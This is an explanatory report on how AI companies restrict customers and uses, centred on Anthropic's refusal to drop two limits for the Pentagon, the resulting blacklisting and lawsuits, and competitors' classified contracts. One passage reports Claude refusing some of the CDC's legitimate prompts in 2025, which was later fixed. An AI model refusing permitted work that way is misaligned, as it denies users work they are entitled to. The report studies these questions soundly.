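# Consistency of AI company use restrictions across countries and customers

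## How AI companies limit who may use their models, and for what

Companies that build or sell large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, publish rules on what customers may do with them, called usage policies or acceptable use policies. These policies list forbidden and restricted uses, and they bind customers because the company includes them in its terms of service or in the model's licence. They are rarely the only rules that apply to a customer. Companies also refuse some buyers, negotiate separate contracts with others, and sell through cloud providers that add their own terms, while governments decide which technology may go abroad. As a result, one customer can be allowed to use a model in a way that another is not. The question of consistency is whether there are good reasons for these differences, and it matters most when the customer is an army, an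 intelligence agency or a foreign state.

### The layers of restriction

Most people see these limits in the usage policy, which the developer writes, enforces and can revise at will. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company's Safeguards Team monitors use and may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer. Google enforces its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* through automated systems and human review. Outsiders learn little about how enforcement works in practice. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 survey of 30 developers, Klyman reported that only three of ten leading companies disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

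A customer restriction limits who may buy or use a model, regardless of purpose. Anthropic lists the countries it serves in a separate Supported Regions Policy, and treats giving someone access in breach of that list as a violation of its usage policy too. Its ban on Chinese-owned customers is also a customer restriction. Other customer restrictions are unrelated to geography. For example, Klyman noted that Alibaba Cloud used the licence of its Qwen-VL model to restrict companies with more than 100 million users. The developer sets these rules and has to find out who its customers are to enforce them.

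Large customers often negotiate their own contracts with developers. These contracts can be stricter or looser than the public rules, and either party can enforce them. The public usually cannot see the terms or how they are enforced. In classified work, the developer may also see little of how its models are used. OpenAI accepts in its principles for national security partnerships that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments.

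Many customers buy access to AI models through a cloud provider or reseller, which may pass on the developer's rules, add its own, or do both. Carahsoft resells software to US government agencies, and Anthropic's terms for those buyers require them to follow its usage and regions policies and to help verify their identity and use. Databricks, a data-platform company, includes OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its own documentation. Microsoft adds its own code of conduct. According to SAMexpert, a firm that advises on software licensing, Microsoft extended that code in June 2026 to other companies' models on Foundry, its platform for AI models. A customer who runs another developer's model there may have to follow both companies' rules, and either company could cut off access. OpenAI now requires businesses to get approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. Klyman wrote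 in 2024 that it was unclear how far private agreements between developers and cloud providers alter the public policies.

Safeguards are technical measures built by the developer, namely training that makes a model refuse requests and classifiers that block its outputs. They work whether or not anyone has read the contract, and they match the written rules only loosely. Anthropic warns users that a blocked output does not by itself indicate a violation. It also runs one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, through which applicants can get access with adjusted safeguards. Two customers under the same written rules can therefore use systems that refuse different things. Companies disagree about how much to rely on safeguards. When announcing its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI accused unnamed competitors of having "relied primarily on usage policies" in national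 security work.

Export controls are the only layer of restrictions that a company can neither write nor waive. A government decides which foreign countries, organisations or people may receive a technology, and it can punish a company that ignores the decision. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's most capable models is an example. Some companies also require their customers to comply with export law. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI in its acceptable use policy, treats a customer's breach of export law as a breach of its own rules (SpaceXSI, 2026).

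### What the published policies forbid

Anthropic and OpenAI revised their usage policies in autumn 2026. Anthropic's new text took effect on 12 November. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the broadest bans on weapons work. Anthropic forbids customers to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons of any sort, to write software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to arm drones and other vehicles. OpenAI forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). xAI's much narrower ban covers "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". It leaves out rifles, missiles and armed drones, although a general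 prohibition on "critically harming human life" might cover some uses of them.

Google's and Microsoft's policies for AI customers do not mention weapons. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates violence. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct forbids use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". In practice, Microsoft decides what this means for defence customers, because nobody reads the sentence literally, which would rule out most of what an army does.

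Unlike a usage policy, which binds customers, Google's AI Principles bound the company itself. They once explicitly ruled out technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", along with certain weapons and surveillance tools. Google removed these pledges in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). It now promises due diligence to "align with" principles of international law and human rights, wording that NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called almost meaningless as a reference to human rights.

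Most of the policies cover surveillance in more detail than weapons. Anthropic's customers may not "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent", and its examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management. They also may not suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest, or identify content for a government to censor. OpenAI bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, facial recognition databases built without consent, and predictions of criminality based solely on profiling. Google has a single line against content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". Microsoft forbids ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of an individual without valid consent, and adds special rules for the police. xAI prohibits stalking, doxing, espionage and invasions of privacy, but has no rule on state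 surveillance.

Hardly any target of a police or intelligence operation has consented to being tracked, so an agency that followed Anthropic's or Google's consent requirement literally could do very little tracking of individuals with either company's models. Neither company's ban distinguishes between citizens and foreigners.

Only OpenAI treats national security as a category of its own. Its customers may not use its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI sets out what it will approve in a separate set of principles, where it refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including the use of force) made without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. It does not exclude offensive military operations, and it says that targeting-related uses are "not categorically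 disallowed", though systems that automate much of the targeting process require heightened scrutiny. Because the public policy flatly bans weapons "use", a private customer who asked for help with targeting would be in breach, while an approved government could get that help.

### Anthropic's government clause and its counterparts

Anthropic places its bans on weapons and surveillance in the part of its policy called Universal Usage Standards, which it describes as "prohibitions that apply to all users and use cases". Just before that list, however, the company reserves the right to agree different restrictions with "certain governmental customers", tailored to each customer's purpose and legal powers. The contractual restrictions and safeguards must be adequate, in "Anthropic's judgment", to mitigate the potential harms.

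The clause is a government exception, a contract term that lets a government customer do something the usage policy forbids to others. Anthropic does not say which governments can qualify or which of the universal prohibitions it might relax, and it does not promise to publish the result. The clause predates the disputes of 2026, since an earlier version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* had it in the same words. One use of the clause is public. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes "contractual exceptions to our general Usage Policy" for carefully selected agencies, which allow its Claude models to do legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples are benign, such as combating human trafficking and identifying covert influence campaigns.

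The exception appears in the policy a few lines above the standards it qualifies, so it would be unfair to call it concealed. But it makes "universal" mean something closer to "by default", and a reader who goes straight to the list of prohibitions will misunderstand what a government may do.

OpenAI publishes the nearest equivalent, though its exceptions are not limited to governments. Under the heading "OpenAI-approved use", the company says it may grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions" to certain restrictions. It also discloses more about how it grants them. It names the factors it reviews, including the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and it limits each exception to the approved partner, use and conditions. In its principles, OpenAI also commits to some refusals "regardless of the partner". Anthropic's usage policy contains no such commitment for its government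 contracts.

The other three companies have nothing so specific. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, and also "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which introduced this language, mentions educational, artistic, journalistic and academic work, but the public-benefit wording could cover much more, including a defence ministry's projects. Microsoft's only general exception is for testing and improving safety systems, but it includes exceptions for the authorities in individual rules, such as the rules against inferring people's sensitive attributes and against categorising people by their biometric data. xAI has no government clause, although it lets customers bypass its safeguards with "official written consent".

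The lack of an exceptions clause in a company's published policy is weak evidence that the company makes no exceptions. Klyman pointed out that firms in prohibited industries, such as weapons manufacturers, may negotiate permissive contracts. The company and its client then know how the model is used, while regulators and the public may assume that the published policy still applies. By this reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI are more transparent because they state in writing that they make exceptions, which also makes them the easiest to accuse of inconsistency.

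### What AI law leaves to contracts

Private contracts matter more because legislation mostly does not limit military AI. The EU's AI Act, the best-known general law on AI, does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). This exclusion applies whether a public body or a private company carries out the activity. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* justifies it on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law already governs defence. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

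The exemption's limits are unclear. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog argues that other laws might limit its effect, as might the difficulty of distinguishing national security from public security. The exemption is therefore harder to apply to a customer such as an interior ministry, which may use the same software to hunt foreign spies and ordinary criminals, than to an army.

Even where the Act does apply, it does little to regulate usage policies. It requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models. Klyman noted that it does not require them to enforce those policies or to forbid any particular use. The law is weaker elsewhere. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions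 that have no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction placed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

Other laws, including the law of armed conflict and national surveillance statutes, still bind armies and intelligence services, but few of their drafters had language models in mind. An "any lawful use" clause, like the one at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, lets the customer do whatever the law permits. Where AI law exempts defence, such a clause leaves only the older law and whatever safeguards remain in the model as limits. The company and the customer have to negotiate any further limits into the contract.

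### When a difference is principled

An AI company can set different rules for different customers and still be consistent. A hospital and an arms manufacturer pose different risks, and a company that ignored this would be consistent only in a trivial sense. Assessing consistency therefore means checking whether the company has reasons for the differences in its rules.

Rules can differ by use, customer or country. xAI forbids work on chemical weapons but does not mention conventional ones. Anthropic's government clause varies the rules by customer. Microsoft bars state and local police departments in the United States from using its AI services for facial recognition, while its worldwide rule for police covers only real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras.

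Finally, rules can differ by the nationality or location of the people affected, who are usually not customers. OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as surveillance "by a government of its own population or other people within its jurisdiction". This definition covers foreigners living in the country but not foreigners abroad, even if the same agency uses the same model and method on both.

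Any of these differences is principled if a stated reason explains it and the company applies that reason everywhere it holds. Microsoft, for example, forbids customers to infer sensitive attributes such as race or religion without the person's explicit consent, but makes an exception for lawful use by officials under judicial oversight "in a jurisdiction that maintains a fair and independent judiciary". The implied reason is that courts can correct abuses. This explains why only some police forces may make such inferences, and it applies in principle to any country, friendly or not. To apply it consistently, Microsoft would have to refuse this exception to every government whose courts lack independence, including governments that are valuable customers. Microsoft's code of conduct does not list the countries that qualify.

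A company can pass the consistency test with a bad reason, as long as it applies that reason evenly. The reason must also rule out some exceptions to count. If a company's only explanation for an exception is that it judged the safeguards adequate, almost any pattern of exceptions would fit. When contracts are confidential, outsiders can often check whether a company gave a reason but not whether it applied that reason to the next customer, so its consistency remains an open question.

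If an export order requires a company to withhold a model from a country, the company has a sufficient reason to do so, but only as far as the order extends. Any inconsistency in what the order requires is the government's, and the test applies to the reasons the government gave. Companies sometimes restrict more than the law requires and still cite national security. They chose those extra restrictions themselves, so it is fair to ask why the same concern did not lead them to refuse someone else.

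## Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon

Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon over the company's usage policy are unusually well documented because they ended in two lawsuits, which put emails and internal memoranda on the public record. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Anthropic loosened its rules for the Pentagon step by step and offered to give up most of what remained, but then lost the Pentagon's classified work over two restrictions that it would not drop.

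### From exceptions to a military contract

Anthropic made exceptions to its general usage policy for foreign intelligence analysis in June 2024, when it offered Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet on Amazon cloud services for US government and intelligence agencies. The permitted uses included warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The rest of the policy still applied, so agencies could not use Claude for disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, or the design or use of weapons. Anthropic limited the exceptions, for the time being, to models at level 2 on its own scale of how dangerous a model could be.

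The military soon had looser terms. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers and supplied through partner companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the policy for military work permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as the analysis of foreign intelligence. In 2024 Anthropic had described its ban on malicious cyber operations as unaffected by the exceptions, though it could argue that a lawful military operation is not "malicious". The military terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

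These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not intervene. For a time, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention worked under tighter technical limits than the armed forces, because the commercial version of Claude had stronger safeguards. In 2025 the model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

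The Pentagon did not object to the two prohibitions in this period. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and according to Lin's judgment, it identified no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2026.

### "Any lawful use"

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the current administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), extended this demand to all AI suppliers. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. OpenAI, Google and xAI reached classified agreements of their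 own.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to give up the two that had always been in its military terms. Lin did not list the others. They were probably substantial, since the company's general policy bans all weapons work and much else that armies do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon.

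Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but a powerful model can automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, for the whole population. A contract that permits any lawful use would permit this wherever it is still legal. In the emails, Anthropic also raised a technical concern that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended" (US persons are chiefly citizens and permanent residents). Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the limit gave little protection to people abroad.

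His objection to autonomous weapons was much less absolute. Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, "may prove critical for our national defense". But he considered today's models too unreliable to power them, and said that the oversight they would need does not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

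Better models would therefore weaken Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons, which rests largely on concerns about reliability, but strengthen its case against mass surveillance. A company that gave only the reliability argument would eventually have to give up the weapons limit, as Amodei more or less said.

### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto

The Pentagon mainly argued that the law sets the limits on military action and that, within those limits, decisions belong to the president and the officials he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite", but said that no vendor would ever hold a veto. According to Fox News, a Pentagon spokesman also denied that the department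 wanted mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement. If the denial was accurate, the two sides were arguing over the right to forbid these uses rather than over any planned operation.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the later litigation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) also raised a practical concern, the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a critical AI vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael gave the court two examples. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the red lines, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

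The first example would be serious if Michael's account is right, because a commander cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. The second is weaker because Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use. Michael also identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

The argument is stronger against a supplier that reviews operations one at a time than against one that sets a fixed limit the buyer knows about in advance and can plan around. Amodei maintained that Anthropic had never tried to restrict use "in an ad hoc manner". The argument also assumes that existing law is an adequate limit, which Anthropic disputed in the case of surveillance. Even if the Pentagon was right that no supplier should have such a say, the obvious remedy was to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.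 The lawsuits arose because the government went much further than changing suppliers.

### The blacklisting

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for vendors that might sabotage government systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he said, he could use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. He published Anthropic's refusal on 26 February.

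At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which on its face covered business unrelated to defence. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, complied within days, though none of them had been involved in the dispute over weapons and surveillance.

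Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers Pentagon contracts, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which can extend to contracts across the government. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

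Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, after both social media posts. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic "insisted on terms of service that would constrain the DoW", and rose again as the company grew "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

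### Lin's judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the statutes provide different routes for a challenge. It won in California on 26 March, when Lin issued the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. She began the order by saying that the case touched on "an important public debate", which she did not try to settle. The injunction suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

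On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Her central finding was that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. The government argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin thought the timing undercut this argument. The restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearances, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The penalties followed one day after Amodei's statement. She also held that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice of the accusations or chance to answer them beforehand.

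Lin next considered § 3252, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a company arguing openly over contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had not told Congress which milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic had no statutory basis.

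The evidence did not support the sabotage theory. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin answered that this is true of any AI supplier's models, and that only the Pentagon's lack of "trust" set Anthropic apart. She saw further signs of pretext in the government's continued dealings with the company, including talks about Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity abilities.

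The evidence that cleared Anthropic of being a saboteur also shows that the company would have had to trust the Pentagon to respect its two limits. If the Pentagon had signed a contract with both prohibitions and then broken them on a classified network, Anthropic would have had no way to stop it and might never have known.

Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal. The government had already appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that case until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

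### The second case

Anthropic has so far lost its challenge to the designation under the other statute, which went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges recognised that Anthropic's refusal was the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, and sided with the Pentagon.

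At the hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the nature of the technology might be enough to justify the supply-risk designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model is "still unpredictable" and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". After Lin's judgment in August, the government told the panel that her decision had no bearing on this case. It argued that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

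Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, so he "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

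The two courts disagree most sharply about what makes Anthropic different from its competitors. Every large language model is opaque and somewhat unpredictable, so if these traits alone justified excluding Anthropic, they would justify excluding its competitors too. The Pentagon's case therefore also depends on its distrust of Anthropic, which grew out of a negotiation over usage restrictions. Lin thought this distrust was no basis for treating a supplier as a saboteur, while the D.C. majority would leave that judgment to Hegseth. If the majority's view prevails, a company that insists on limits to military use could lose the contract it was negotiating and also be excluded from the Pentagon's entire supply chain.

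Anthropic made much the same point when it asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it complained of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need for evidence of hostility or bad motive. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had stated what threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

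The petition was still pending in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems. Under Lin's judgment, it cannot forbid those contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and civilian agencies cannot enforce Trump's order.

### How much Anthropic gave up, and how much it kept

Anthropic's two limits cost it money, though the exact amount is uncertain. The company estimated before Lin's court that the full set of penalties would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, but the injunction prevented much of the damage. The government cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin gave them little weight because they described the period after she had intervened.

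Anthropic did lose some business, including a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract that switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic with their worries. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that 90 per cent of its classified AI workload had already left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow.

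Anthropic turned the Pentagon down after Hegseth had spelled out the penalties, when it could not know that a court would block most of them. The refusal is better evidence of commitment than anything in a published policy, which a company can write at little risk. Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting the negotiations for public relations, and the company's stand did bring it much favourable attention, but the threatened penalties make publicity a poor explanation for the refusal.

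Anthropic was much less firm about the rest of its policy. In 2024 it made a single exception and listed the bans that would remain. By early 2026 it had allowed offensive cyber operations and had offered to drop most of the restrictions still in its military terms. It explained publicly that democracies need AI to defend themselves and that the military, "not private companies, makes military decisions". This is a real reason to treat an army differently from a private customer, but it applies to nearly everything an army might want to do, so it cannot explain why Anthropic kept its two limits. Anthropic defended those with separate arguments that surveillance law is outdated and models are unreliable.

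Even the two remaining limits may have been less rigid than "red line" implies. If Michael described the December meeting accurately, Anthropic was prepared to consider exceptions on request. The limits would then have worked more like a requirement to ask permission, which is harder for a military to accept in practice than an absolute ban, though less restrictive in principle.

Both of Anthropic's arguments also apply outside the United States. A model too unreliable to choose targets for the US Army is too unreliable for any other army, and privacy law has fallen behind AI in many democracies. To be consistent, Anthropic would have to include the same two limits in a contract with any allied government. It would also have to consider the same concessions for allies with comparable legal safeguards, since its appeal to the defence of democracy applies to them too.

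It is unclear whether Anthropic has done so. The cloud services it announced in 2024 were for American agencies. The only foreign government body it named was the UK's AI Safety Institute, which it mentioned only as a tester of one of its models. Anthropic need not disclose what it agrees under its government clause, so an allied defence ministry could have terms as generous as the Pentagon's, or none at all, without the public knowing.

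## The classified contracts of OpenAI, Google and xAI

Three of Anthropic's competitors accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work, xAI and OpenAI in February 2026 and Google in April. All three let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, but the surrounding terms seem to differ a good deal. OpenAI has published parts of its contract. Most of what outsiders know about Google's contract comes from one anonymous source, and the text of xAI's is secret. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies, including these three. In a July letter to Hegseth, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress had learned nothing about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use".

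### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI announced its agreement hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. It published excerpts the next day, 28 February, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and added an amendment on 2 March. The company has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It claimed that the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. But the red lines are in OpenAI's own words, and the contract's restrictions are narrower.

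OpenAI's first clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". It forbids uses that are already illegal and perhaps uses that ignore those protocols, though the published text does not identify them. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements and is the first to judge what is lawful. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an analysis by a specialist in procurement law, describes this as the main difference from Anthropic's approach. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, whereas OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the government interprets.

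The weapons sentence bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and for rigorous testing, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and Warren noted that no statute does either. Similarly, the limit on high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a human's approval under the same laws, regulations and policies. Neither limit stops the Pentagon from asking a model to propose targets for an officer to approve.

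The Pentagon could also rewrite its own directive. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published sentence dates the directive to January 2023 but puts no date on "law, regulation, or Department policy", and Tillipman points out that nobody can assess OpenAI's claim without the full agreement. Even if later changes don't apply, the current policy already permits some autonomous weapons.

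On surveillance, the February text barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", again by reference to existing law. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, published within days, objected that almost any constraint would make monitoring "constrained", and that data for sale might not count as private. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it buys bulk smartphone location data and does not think it needs a warrant. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do such things. She also conceded that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", but insisted that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

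The amendment of 2 March is much better on this point. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. A second sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data the government has bought. The ban omits the words "unconstrained" and "mass", so on its face it also covers surveillance of a single American.

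Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon had reportedly collapsed over commercial data three days earlier. Transformer reports that people briefed on the negotiations told *The New York Times* that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to make a binding promise not to use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans. If they were right, the Pentagon soon gave OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered another company any terms that he withheld from Anthropic in February.

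The qualifications may explain why the Pentagon could accept the new language. The contract excerpts do not define "domestic surveillance", and Tillipman warns that "intentionally" might exempt information about Americans that turns up during another task. For example, an analyst who asked a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts could end up with profiles of many Americans and truthfully say this was unintentional. The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", might also limit the ban rather than reinforce it. The clause does not protect foreigners abroad.

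OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This restriction covers any use by those agencies, but it does not bar the rest of the armed forces from using the services for intelligence work, for which the February text has its own rules. The assurance appears only in OpenAI's summary, not in the language it quotes, so its legal force is unclear. Still, OpenAI was stricter here than Anthropic, which, according to the same *New York Times* report, was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law.

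The agreement allows only cloud deployment, so OpenAI does not put its models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. OpenAI concludes that its models therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons. Cloud deployment does rule out a weapon that carries the model on board, but it does not guarantee what OpenAI claims, because a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network. The restriction is still useful, because relying on a network would be impractical where communications are slow or jammed, which is also where an army has most to gain from autonomy.

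OpenAI relies most on its "safety stack", the classifiers and other safeguards that it runs around the model. It says it keeps "full discretion" over them and can use them to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It will also have engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". Unlike a contract clause, safeguards can block a use as it happens. But "full discretion" is again OpenAI's description, not quoted contract language, and Tillipman asks which would prevail if the safeguards blocked a lawful request. Hegseth's January memorandum suggests the Pentagon would side with the request, since he told officials in it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

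Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to accept that the company's position depended on goodwill. He told staff in March that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Contract records that came out in September show that the Pentagon wanted a model that refused fewer requests. The Intercept, a news site, obtained more than 400 pages through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the agreements that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on their models, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of future systems. The Pentagon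 hoped the exchange would help refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

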